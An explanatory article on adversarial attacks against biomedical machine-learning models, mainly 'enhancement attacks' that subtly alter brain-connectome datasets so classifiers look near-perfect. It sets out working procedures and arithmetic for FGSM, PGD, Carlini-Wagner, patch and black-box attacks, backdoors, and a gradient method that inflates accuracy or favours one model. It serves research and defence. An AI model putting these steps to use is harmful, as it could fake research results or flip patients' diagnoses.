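# Gradient-Based Enhancement Attacks on Biomedical Machine Learning and What They Mean for Clinical Use

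## What is an enhancement attack?

In an enhancement attack, someone who controls a research dataset makes small changes to it that cause the machine-learning models researchers train and test on it to look far more accurate than they are. "Enhancement" here refers to the inflated accuracy figure, not to making a picture sharper, as it usually does in imaging.

In the central demonstration in *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2023) used classifiers (programs that assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories) to sort brain scans of 245 people into four groups: healthy volunteers, and people with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder. The classifiers were right about half the time, which is close to what a program could achieve without using the scans, because the groups are very unequal. The scans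 came from a public collection at the University of California, Los Angeles. *A phenome-wide examination of neural and cognitive function*, the article that documents the collection, lists 130 healthy people among 272 participants, so a program that answered "healthy" every time would be right in 47.8% of cases.

The researchers then altered the data slightly and ran the same kinds of classifier again. Accuracy rose to about 99%, although the altered data still correlated with the originals at r = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The diagnoses were unchanged, and the classifiers had learned nothing new about schizophrenia. Rosenblatt's team disclosed the alterations, which they made to show that someone else could do the same in secret.

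### The data and the models

The classifiers in this case took functional connectomes as input, not images of brains. A functional connectome is a table of how closely the activity of each pair of brain regions rises and falls together. Functional MRI records a signal related to blood oxygen every second or so while a person lies in the scanner. Researchers average that signal within each region to get one time series per region, then compute the correlation between every pair of series. *Transdiagnostic similarities and distinctions in brain networks associated with autistic social impairments* describes the resulting table for a brain map with 268 regions, the number Rosenblatt's team also used. The table has 268 rows and 268 columns, and each entry is an "edge", the strength of one connection. Because the table is symmetrical and its diagonal carries no information, it has 268 × 267 /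 2 = 35,778 distinct edges. Finer maps give more edges, such as the 61,776 from the 352 regions in *Brain functional connectivity predicts depression and anxiety during childhood and adolescence*.

A radiologist who looks at a chest X-ray may notice that something is off. Nobody reads 35,778 correlations by eye.

Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers for such a table. It multiplies each edge by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability. A neural network does something similar in several layers. Training means finding weights that make the average loss, a measure of error, small. A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If the model gives the true diagnosis a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69; at 0.99 it is 0.01. Training proceeds in many small steps. At each step the software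 computes a gradient, which lists how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

An input gradient comes from the same calculation with the weights held still and the data free to move. It lists how much the loss would change if each pixel of an image, or each edge of a connectome, changed slightly. For logistic regression with two categories, the entry for feature *i* is

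(p − y) × wᵢ

where *p* is the probability the model gives to disease, *y* is 1 if the person really has the disease and 0 if not, and *wᵢ* is the weight on that feature. Suppose a patient has the disease (y = 1), the model is undecided (p = 0.5) and the weight on some edge is 2. The entry is then −1, so raising that edge by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.01. That is a tiny gain, but there are 35,777 other edges to adjust. The same list serves opposite purposes: someone who wants the model to fail on this patient lowers the edge, and someone who wants the model to look good raises it.

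Accuracy on the training data means little, because a flexible model can memorise its examples. Researchers therefore test a model on people whose data it was not trained on, usually by cross-validation when participants are scarce. *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* explains the procedure using data split into three parts. The researcher trains the model on two parts, tests it on the third, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing.

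The method depends on keeping training and test data separate, and researchers sometimes break this separation by accident, which is called data leakage. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*. In one of their datasets, a properly separated analysis could not predict attention problems from connectomes, and predicted and actual scores correlated at only 0.01. When the researchers chose which edges to use based on data from all participants, including those in the test set, the correlation rose to 0.48.

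In an enhancement attack, the attacker adds an artificial signal to the data before it is split, so the same signal appears in both the training and test participants' data. Cross-validation then confirms the false result, even when the analysis is done correctly.

### Evasion, poisoning and enhancement

Security researchers already had two broad categories for tampering with data, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) separates by timing in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In an evasion attack, which comes after training, the attacker changes an input, often so slightly that a person would not notice, and the model gives a different answer. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. A poisoning attack comes during training, when the attacker adds or changes some of the training examples, and the model misbehaves once it is in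 use.

Poisoning attacks can have different goals. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish attacks that raise the model's overall error rate from attacks that make it fail only on particular cases. They also describe backdoor attacks, in which the attacker uses the training data to make the model assign a chosen label to any input containing a hidden pattern. The victim in their account is typically someone who collects training data from outside sources or pays another company to train the model.

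An attacker's method depends on what the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's parameters, and can calculate input gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little more than the model's outputs and generally cannot calculate gradients, as *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) notes. The attacker can instead query the model many times and use the outputs to refine the change, or train a substitute model on similar data, compute the change there and try it on the target. A change that works on both models is said to transfer. NIST also recognises gray-box attacks, for example by someone who knows a model's design but not its parameters.

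| | Evasion | Poisoning | Enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the attacker is | Someone who can alter the inputs to a finished model | Someone who supplies training data, or who trains the model for others | Someone who controls the whole dataset |
| Data the attacker can change | New inputs only | Usually a fraction of the training data; for a backdoor, new inputs as well | Every case, for training and for testing |
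| What the attacker knows | Anything from the full model to its answers alone | Anything from the full system to very little | All the data and labels, and the models too |
| What the attacker wants | A wrong answer on a given input | A model that fails in general, on chosen cases, or when a hidden pattern appears | An accuracy score that the original data do not support |

Enhancement attacks fit poorly into the older scheme. NIST's index of attacks has no entry for them, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, although an enhancement attacker also controls both from the start. The omission is understandable because NIST classifies attacks on predictive systems by whether the system becomes unavailable, performs against its intended purpose, or leaks private information. An enhanced model appears to perform its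 purpose very well, which deceives the people who read its accuracy figure.

The enhancement attacker has the most access to data of the three. An evasion attacker has to work with a finished model. A poisoner usually controls only part of the training data, and the effect may not survive training. The enhancement attacker controls both the training and test data. *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* rates this attacker's knowledge above even the white-box level, which makes sense because there is no outside system to learn about.

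An attacker who controls the dataset can also publish it. If a researcher only typed a made-up 99% into a results table, a colleague could discover the fraud by asking for the data and repeating the analysis. With an enhanced dataset, the attacker can post the data online with code that contains no manipulation, and every laboratory that runs the code on that data will also get 99%. Because open data is normally a good reason to trust a result, publishing the enhanced dataset makes the fraud more convincing.

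Wu, Li and colleagues point out in *The Challenges and Prospects of Brain-based Prediction of Behavior* that a researcher can raise accuracy more crudely, by keeping only the participants whose data suit the model. Readers can detect this if the paper reports its exclusion criteria faithfully. Small changes to everyone's data require no exclusions, so those criteria would not reveal them.

An enhancement attack works only on data the attacker can alter. The false accuracy should disappear at another hospital, where nobody has altered the patients' scans. The attack also does not directly change any patient's diagnosis, which an evasion attack on a working clinical system could do.

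### Where the idea came from

The idea grew out of research at Yale on whether connectome-based models can be trusted. In 2021, Matthew Rosenblatt and colleagues posted a preprint, *Can we trust machine learning in fMRI?*, about simple adversarial attacks that "break" such models. In *Data Poisoning Attack and Defenses in Connectome-Based Predictive Models*, Rosenblatt and Scheinost (2022) built a backdoor into one by manipulating part of its training data. This made the model misclassify a specific subset of the test cases without affecting the rest. Two defences reduced the effect but did not prevent it completely.

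The opposite danger got its name in 2023. *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations*, published in *Patterns* that May, covers both adversarial noise that ruins predictions and "enhancement attacks" that falsely improve them. The paper's code lists four brain-imaging datasets, all open to other researchers, including the Human Connectome Project and the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study. Wu and colleagues, whose review Scheinost co-wrote, describe the enhancement method as adding to the imaging data a pattern that correlates with whatever the model is supposed to predict. This made accuracy almost perfect. Very minor adversarial changes could reduce it to 0%, meaning the model got every case wrong, which is much worse than guessing. Both the enhanced and the adversarially altered data still correlated with the originals at 0.99, and other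 analyses of the same connectomes were unaffected.

*Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, first posted in January 2023 and revised that August, uses gradients to decide how each feature should change. It also introduces a variant that favours one method over another. On data altered in this way, a simple neural network beat logistic regression by 17%, although the original data showed no difference between the two. Someone with no interest in psychiatry could use this variant to make a new algorithm look better than an old one.

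## How can a gradient make a model misread a medical image?

Most of the mathematics behind enhancement attacks comes from evasion attacks, which researchers developed on photographs and handwritten digits before trying them on medical images. An evasion attack slightly changes a scan's pixel values without altering the anatomy it shows, unlike tampering that paints a tumour into the scan.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attack as a maximisation problem. Let *x* be the image, as a list of pixel values, *y* its correct label, *θ* the model's parameters and *L* the loss. The attacker looks for the change *δ* that will

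maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*

The attack changes only the pixels and leaves *θ* fixed. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any one pixel may change. Without a limit the problem would be pointless, because even a budget of half the brightness range would let the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier could tell them apart.

The most common way to limit the change is to cap how much each pixel can change. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also built attacks that limit the number of altered pixels or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images. They note that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly.

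The formula requires the correct label, *y*, which the attacker may not know. In that case, the attacker can use the model's own prediction as *y* and try to change that prediction. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* points out that the same method can attack tasks other than diagnosis, such as outlining a tumour, if the attacker swaps in the loss for that task.

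### The fast gradient sign method

No formula solves this maximisation exactly for a deep network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a shortcut. They treated the loss as if it changed in a straight line with each pixel, at the rate given by the input gradient. The best change is then easy to write down:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

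The symbol ∇ₓL stands for the input gradient. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1. The attacker brightens or darkens each pixel by ε, whichever would raise the loss. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient changes by the full ε, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another. The attack needs one gradient calculation.

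For logistic regression the shortcut is exact, because the model's score is a linear function of its input. Goodfellow and his co-authors tested this on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε at a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%. That is a large change to the image, although people can still read the digits.

A medical image has many more pixels than a small picture of a digit, so the attacker can change each pixel by much less. Suppose a linear model reads a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in all), with each pixel valued from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The model adds the weighted pixels and a constant to get the log-odds of disease, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the probability of disease. For one patient it gives p = 0.80, so the log-odds are ln 4, or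 about 1.39.

The attacker now changes each pixel by 1/255, which is one grey level in an ordinary 8-bit image. Pixels with positive weights get darker and pixels with negative weights get brighter, so each change lowers the log-odds by 0.01/255, or about 0.00004. Over the whole image this comes to

50,176 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 1.97

The log-odds fall from 1.39 to −0.58, so the probability of disease falls from 0.80 to about 0.36. If the threshold for reporting disease is 0.5, this patient's result changes from positive to negative.

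Changing about 35,400 of the pixels by one grey level would be enough to bring the probability down to 0.5, so the attacker can leave the rest unchanged. This helps in practice because some pixels in a real X-ray are already black and cannot get any darker.

The attack depends on changing each pixel in the right direction. If the attacker tossed a coin to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel, the effects would mostly cancel out. The log-odds would typically shift by about 0.009, and the probability would stay at 0.80.

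### Projected gradient descent

A deep network's loss curves as the pixels change, so a gradient calculated at the original image becomes less accurate as the attacker moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient at each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)))

In the version used by Mądry and his co-authors, the attacker starts by adding a little random noise to the original image, within the budget. At each step, the software runs the current image *xᵗ* through the model, computes the input gradient and moves every pixel up or down by the step size α. The projection, Π, then moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The attacker repeats this step a fixed number of times. The loss goes up despite the word "descent", because the attacker descends on the negative of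 the loss.

Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, used 20 steps of ε/10 each. Together, these steps can move a pixel by 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, so a pixel that starts at the wrong end can still reach the other.

Many small steps might still end on a minor peak of the loss and miss a much higher one nearby. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they could not rule out rare, isolated peaks. Their test images were handwritten digits and small photographs.

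How much the extra steps matter depends on the model. Ma's team attacked models for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin images with ε = 1/255. After a single fast-gradient step, the models were still right on 1.2% of retinal images, 1.9% of X-rays and 30.0% of skin images. After 20 steps of PGD, the figures were 0%, 0% and 0.4%. A hospital that tested only the one-step attack would have overestimated the skin model's resistance to tampering. At a smaller ε of 0.3/255, the extra steps mattered for chest X-rays too, with 16.3% still correct after one step and 0.6% after PGD.

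### Carlini-Wagner and patch attacks

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round. Their attacker chooses a wrong answer *t* and looks for the smallest change that produces it:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c × f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(Z_other(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ)

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and the *Z* values are logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. *Z_t* is the score of the wrong answer the attacker has chosen, and *Z_other* is the highest score among the rest. The function *f* is positive while *Z_t* is below *Z_other* and reaches zero when they are equal. Setting κ above zero makes the attack continue until *Z_t* exceeds *Z_other* by a clear margin. The constant *c* balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the software finds a suitable value by repeated trial.

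The attack uses logits because probabilities barely change when a model is confident. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the gradient of one probability-based objective averaged about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the altered one, so no single value of *c* suits both. They compared seven objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst.

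An 8-bit file stores only whole grey levels, so saving an image may erase a very small change. Earlier work had mostly ignored this problem. Carlini and Wagner rounded their altered images to whole levels and repaired any that no longer fooled the model. In one extreme case, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel fooled a large photograph classifier.

This refinement was hardly needed against the medical models. When Ma and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner loss in a PGD-style attack at ε = 1/255, accuracy fell to between 0% and 0.2%, almost exactly the same as with ordinary PGD.

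A patch attacker gives up on hiding the change. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, replaced part of a picture with a small, brightly patterned image and let its pixels take any value. They chose the patch *p* to

maximise the average of log P(t | A(p, x, l, r)) over images *x*, positions *l* and rotations and sizes *r*

where *A* is the operation of pasting the patch into the picture and P(t | …) is the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. Averaging over many pictures and placements produces a patch that works on images the attacker has never seen. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier gave "banana" a probability of 97% for a photograph of a banana on a table. With a printed sticker beside the banana, it gave "toaster" 99%. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, worked much less well.

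### The 2018 experiment on medical models

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, applied PGD and the patch to medical images, with insurance fraud in mind. They built three classifiers modelled on well-known systems of the time. One detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer in photographs of the retina, one detected pneumothorax (collapsed lung) in chest X-rays, and one distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions. Each was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained first on ordinary photographs and then on public medical images. No patient's retinal photographs or X-rays appeared in both the training and test data.

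The researchers ran PGD for 20 steps with ε = 0.02, always targeting the wrong diagnosis. They also made patches, and tried both attacks in white-box and black-box form. For the black-box attacks, they computed the change on a separately trained model with the same architecture, then tested the altered images on the target model. The table gives the share of images that each model still classified correctly.

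| Images shown to the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary medical image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

White-box PGD made the models do worse than random guessing. They misread every image, with an average confidence of 100%. Black-box PGD was weaker, especially on skin images, where the models still got more than a third right. The black-box patch was far more effective on those images, so an attacker without access to the model's internals may have more success with a patch if a visible mark is acceptable.

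The last row of the table is a control, since a patch might cause errors simply by covering the diseased part of the picture. Finlayson's team made patches from the real medical images that the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong diagnosis, and pasted them in at the same scale. These patches reduced accuracy much less than the adversarial patches did.

For chest X-rays, though, the 92.1% accuracy understates the harm done by the ordinary patch. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the ordinary patch, the chest model's AUC fell from 0.937 to 0.539. Accuracy probably stayed high because most of the X-rays showed no pneumothorax, so a model could score well by calling nearly everything clear. The skin model's AUC also fell to about 0.5. The ordinary patch therefore seriously impaired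 two of the three models, through obstruction or the misleading tissue it contained, but it did not reverse their answers. The adversarial patches drove the AUC to 0.004 or less on all three tasks, meaning that the models ranked almost every healthy case above almost every diseased one.

Finlayson and colleagues reported no matching control for PGD, such as random noise of the same strength. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) included such a control in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*. They computed fast-gradient changes for retinal photographs, then made a control version of each by randomly shuffling its values across the pixels. The original changes cut the target models' average AUC from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled ones lowered it only to 0.85.

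It is less clear whether people would have noticed the altered images. Finlayson's team described all the PGD changes as imperceptible, but this was their own impression. Their paper gives ε = 0.02 without stating the scale of the pixel values. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, this was about five grey levels out of 255; if they ran from −1 to 1, it was about two and a half. Bortsova's team used 0.02 on the scale from −1 to 1 and compared images side by side. They found the change almost invisible in retinal photographs and subtle but visible in chest X-rays. This was also their own judgement, and they recommended a blinded test with medical experts.

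PGD also requires digital access to each image before it reaches the model, because each image needs its own change. An attacker could instead prepare a patch in advance and place it in front of the camera, which requires no digital access.

### Attacking a model from outside

An outsider who lacks the model's parameters can't compute its gradient directly. If the model returns probabilities, the outsider can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the probability changes. Doing this one pixel at a time would take about 50,000 queries for a single gradient of the 224 by 224 image in the earlier example. Practical methods need fewer queries, but a stream of near-identical images may still attract attention.

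The other source of gradients is a substitute model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) showed how to build one from only the labels the target returns, without access to its training data or design. The attacker collects a very small set of images, such as ten of each handwritten digit, and has the target label them. The attacker trains a substitute on those labels, then uses its gradients to find the directions in which the substitute's answers change fastest. The attacker shifts each image slightly in those directions to make a new one and has the target label it. After several rounds, the substitute divides the categories in roughly the same places as the target. Querying the target with random noise did not work, because the noise looked nothing like the real inputs.

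The attacker then runs a white-box attack on the substitute and hopes that the altered inputs also fool the target model. Papernot's team tried this on models they had trained through three commercial services. The models misclassified 84% (MetaMind), 96% (Amazon) and 89% (Google) of the altered inputs. None of them was a medical system.

Researchers disagree about which kind of outside attacker is the more realistic threat. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) treats attackers who query the target model repeatedly as more realistic, while Bortsova and her co-authors consider an attacker who cannot query it at all more realistic for medical imaging. The answer depends on whether a given hospital or company lets someone submit images repeatedly and see the results.

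Without querying the target, the attacker has to train the substitute on other data and guess the target's architecture, its training images, how those images were resized and prepared, and whether the network was first trained on ordinary photographs. Wrong guesses weaken the attack. In Bortsova and colleagues' retinal tests, the target models had an average AUC of 0.86 on unaltered images. Attacks from a substitute with the same architecture and training images lowered it to 0.44. With a different architecture the AUC fell only to 0.55, and with the same architecture but different patients' images it fell to 0.56. When the architecture and patients were both different and the substitute had only half as many training images, the AUC fell only to 0.80.

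Papernot's team had found that the substitute's architecture made relatively little difference. That is compatible with Bortsova's result, because Papernot's attacker could query the target and correct the substitute wherever the two disagreed, while Bortsova's attacker had no such feedback.

In Finlayson's black-box tests, the substitutes had the same architecture as the targets and, as Bortsova's team points out, the same training data. An outsider who had to guess both would probably do worse than the table suggests. The architecture is easy to guess, but private training images are much harder. Finlayson's team observed that most successful medical imaging models of the time were versions of a few standard networks, and that developers usually published which one they had used.

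The attack that works best on the substitute does not always transfer best to the target. In Bortsova's retinal tests at the same budget, the fast gradient sign method reduced the target's AUC to 0.44 and PGD only to 0.56, although PGD is usually the stronger white-box attack. PGD's extra steps may fit the change too closely to peculiarities of the substitute that the target does not share. Attackers can counter this by using several substitutes at once. Brown and colleagues trained a patch on four photograph classifiers together and used it successfully on a fifth.

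The same methods remain in use on newer systems. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), attacks made directly on pixels still dominate chest X-ray research. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a transfer attack on GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model, tested on 100 chest X-rays.

Transfer is never guaranteed, as *Contract And Conquer* (2026) notes, and an attacker who cannot query the target may not learn whether a change worked until after using it. A failed attempt does not prove that the target is safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested transfer among 60 detectors and found that a target that mostly resists attacks made with one substitute can still be vulnerable to attacks made with another.

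## How can a gradient make a model look more accurate than it is?

An evasion attacker uses the input gradient to make a trained model fail on one image. Someone who controls a whole dataset can use the same gradient to alter every case in the opposite direction, so that models later trained and tested on the data appear accurate. The Yale group that named enhancement attacks began with a simpler method that needs no gradient and makes it easiest to see what the attacker adds to the data.

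### Adding a pattern that follows the outcome

The enhancement attack in *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations*, the 2023 paper in *Patterns*, suits regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a memory score, instead of a category. The attacker adds to each person's connectome a faint pattern that correlates with that number. The simplest way to do this is

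x′ = x + a × z × u

Here *x* is the person's list of edges, and *u* is a fixed pattern with one entry per edge. *z* is how many standard deviations the person's score is above or below the average, and *a* sets the strength of the pattern. The attacker can calculate all this because anyone who has the dataset also has the scores.

Suppose the pattern raises one edge by 0.01 for every standard deviation of memory score. Someone two standard deviations above the average gains 0.02 on that edge, and someone one standard deviation below it loses 0.01. Suppose also that the edge originally had no correlation with memory and varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. After the change, its correlation with the memory score is about 0.05. That is too small to attract attention, but a model that adds up tens of thousands of such edges can still recover the score.

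In honest studies with large samples, Wu and colleagues note, brain-based predictions usually correlate with people's actual scores at about 0.2 to 0.4. A near-perfect prediction would therefore attract attention and some suspicion. But the *Patterns* paper concludes that an attacker can reach any accuracy they want, so a careful one could stop at a believable correlation of 0.6.

Wu and colleagues warn that, besides inflating accuracy, an enhancement can make a model learn relationships between brain and behaviour that the original data do not contain. Neuroscientists often examine trained models to find out which brain connections matter for memory or attention, so they could mistake the attacker's pattern for a finding about the brain.

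### Moving each case towards its correct label

Diagnoses such as schizophrenia and bipolar disorder are harder to handle in this way because they have no order, so the attacker has no single number by which to multiply the pattern. *Gradient-based enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning* (Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost, 2023) instead uses a trained classifier to determine the direction of the change. It is the published version of *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*.

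The procedure borrows its structure from cross-validation:

1. The attacker divides the dataset into several parts, or folds, and sets one aside.
2. The attacker trains a classifier on the remaining folds.
3. For each case in the fold set aside, the software computes the input gradient of the loss, using the case's correct label.
4. The software moves the case a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss.
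5. The attacker repeats this with each of the other folds, until every case has moved once.

The change in step 4 is

x′ = x − λ × g

where *g* is the input gradient, scaled so that its total length is 1, and λ is the distance that the case moves. The fast gradient sign method *adds* a multiple of the gradient's signs to raise the loss, while an enhancement attacker subtracts the gradient to lower it.

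The two attacks also spread the change differently. Rosenblatt and his co-authors kept the relative sizes of the gradient's entries as well as their signs, so edges with more influence on the classifier's output change more. Each edge still changes only slightly, typically by about 0.016 with λ = 3 and 35,778 edges.

The attacker holds out each fold instead of training one classifier on everyone because a flexible classifier can memorise its training cases, and its gradient at a memorised case may have little to do with the rest of the data. Holding cases out also imitates what an honest researcher will later do with the dataset. The gradient directions stay consistent from fold to fold because the classifiers share most of their training data. With ten folds, any two training sets share eight-ninths of their cases.

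The attack works even if the original classifier is inaccurate. If the classifier is right only about half the time, as it was on the four diagnostic groups, its weights may reflect little more than chance differences between the people in the sample. The attacker shifts the data of people with one diagnosis in one direction along those weights, and the data of people with another diagnosis in the opposite direction. The weights then separate the groups in the altered data.

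For simple linear models, Rosenblatt's team got the best results by calculating all the changes first and updating the dataset once at the end. For neural networks, it worked better to update each fold immediately, so that the next classifier trained partly on data that had already been altered. The paper doesn't explain why. Neural networks start from random weights and can reach different solutions each time, so the altered cases may help by steering each new network towards the directions chosen earlier.

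### One patient, step by step

A linear classifier with only two features is enough to show the arithmetic. Let its weights be (0.6, 0.8). It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results and reports disease if the score is above zero. A patient who has the disease lies at (0.5, −0.5), so the score is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.1

The classifier wrongly calls this patient healthy. For someone who has the disease, the loss falls as the score rises, so the loss gradient points directly against the weights, and subtracting it means moving along them. The weights already have a length of 1, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, so no scaling is needed. With λ = 0.3, the patient moves to

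(0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6, −0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8) = (0.68, −0.26)

and the new score is 0.6 × 0.68 − 0.8 × 0.26 = 0.2. The classifier now gives the right answer. An evasion attacker who started from the altered patient would subtract the same 0.3 × (0.6, 0.8), return the patient to (0.5, −0.5) and bring back the wrong answer.

Now suppose that a healthy volunteer has the same measurements as the patient, (0.5, −0.5). No classifier could tell the two apart from these features. The attacker moves the volunteer's data in the opposite direction, to (0.32, −0.74), where the score is −0.4. The two people's scores now differ by 0.6, only because the attacker knew their diagnoses.

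An enhancement attack adds information about each case's label to its features. Correct cross-validation cannot remove this information, because the test cases already contain it.

The example also shows how similar the two methods can be. For a linear classifier with two groups, the attacker adds λ times the weights to each person's data in one group and subtracts it from each person's data in the other. This is the *Patterns* formula with *z* equal to +1 or −1 and the weights as the pattern. The methods differ more with a neural network because the gradient can vary from person to person.

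### The main experiment

Rosenblatt, Dadashkarimi and Scheinost tested the method on data from the 245 people in the University of California, Los Angeles collection. Of these, 117 had no diagnosis, 46 had schizophrenia, 44 had bipolar disorder and 38 had attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

They used three common types of classifier: logistic regression, a small neural network with three layers, and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between groups.

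After altering the data, the researchers analyzed it as a recipient unaware of the attack would. They ran fivefold cross-validation with ten random starting points. For the two linear models, they also searched five values, from 0.0001 to 1, for the best setting of a parameter that controls how strongly training discourages large weights. The attack had used one fixed value, so the enhancement did not depend on the recipient copying the attacker's settings exactly. The researchers did not run this search for the neural network because it would have taken too much computing.

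All three types of classifier rose from about 50% to 99%, or from roughly 120 correct diagnoses to about 243.

The correlation of 0.99 between original and altered features is good evidence that the changes were small compared with the data as a whole, but weaker evidence that nobody would notice them. Rosenblatt and his co-authors expected that an independent researcher would see nothing wrong, but they did not test this by showing the altered data to independent researchers.

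### Transfer to other models

The researchers also tested whether the enhancement would transfer to a different type of classifier. They altered the data using each of the three types in turn, then trained and tested the other two on the altered data. The enhancement transferred in every combination, so a sceptical colleague who reanalysed the altered data with, for example, a neural network instead of a support vector machine would find the false result confirmed.

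Transfer between models is less reliable in evasion attacks, as the retinal experiments by Bortsova's team showed. The target model is already trained, and the altered image has to cross a decision boundary that the attacker may have guessed wrongly. An enhancement attacker has an advantage because the second model trains on the altered data and can learn the planted signal.

The researchers then predicted the self-reported sex of 1,126 people in a second dataset, the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort. They also tried BrainNetCNN, a deep network designed for connectomes, on the original four-group task.

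| Task | Model | Original accuracy | After enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four diagnostic groups (245 people) | Support vector machine, logistic regression and small neural network | about 50% each | about 99% each |
| Four diagnostic groups (245 people) | BrainNetCNN | 41.10% | 79.31% |
| Self-reported sex (1,126 people) | Support vector machine | 79.40% | 100% |
| Self-reported sex (1,126 people) | Logistic regression | 79.13% | 100% |
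| Self-reported sex (1,126 people) | Small neural network | 76.47% | 99.91% |

The Philadelphia sample is more than four times as large, and its original data already contained a real signal. An accuracy of 99.91% among 1,126 people means about one person was misclassified. The attack therefore works both on data that predict almost nothing about the outcome and on data that predict it fairly well. The second case may be more worrying in practice, because researchers who already expect a model to reach 79% might not find 90% very surprising.

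The attack worked less well on BrainNetCNN. The model was a poor fit for this dataset, since its original accuracy was 41.10% and a program that ignored the scans could reach 47.76%. Enhancement raised its accuracy to only about 79%, although the attacker used a larger step (λ = 3) than on the Philadelphia data (λ = 2). A deep network's gradient can vary a lot between people and between training runs, which may have made the pushes less consistent, but the paper does not test this explanation. Anyone who believed the 79% figure would still consider it a remarkable result for a four-way psychiatric diagnosis.

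### Making one method beat another

Transfer is a problem for an attacker who wants to promote one method. If altering the data to benefit a new neural network also raises the older methods to 99%, the new network will look no better than they do. Rosenblatt's team needed a change that would help the favoured model without helping its rival.

Their solution starts from two gradients computed on the same held-out case, g₁ for the favoured model and g₂ for the rival. The attacker keeps only the part of g₁ that lies at right angles to g₂:

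g₁′ = g₁ − ((g₁ · g₂) / (g₂ · g₂)) × g₂

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Moving a case a small enough step along g₁′ changes the favoured model's loss but not the rival's.

The patient from the earlier example, at (0.5, −0.5), illustrates this. The favoured model still has weights (0.6, 0.8), while the rival uses only the second feature, with weights (0, 1). The favoured model's score is −0.1 and the rival's is −0.5, so both are wrong. The ordinary push of 0.3 along the favoured model's weights would also raise the rival's score, to −0.26.

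The part of (0.6, 0.8) at right angles to (0, 1) is (0.6, 0). Moving the patient by 0.3 times this amount gives (0.68, −0.5). The favoured model's score becomes 0.008, which is only just correct, and the rival's score stays at −0.5. The favoured model's score rises by 0.108 instead of 0.3 because the rival also relied on most of what the favoured model relied on, and the attacker had to give that up.

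There is a further problem. The rival in this example ignores the first feature, but only until somebody retrains it. Once the first feature predicts the diagnosis, a retrained rival can start using it. The attacker therefore adds a second term that works against the rival:

x′ = x − λ × (g₁′ − η × g₂′)

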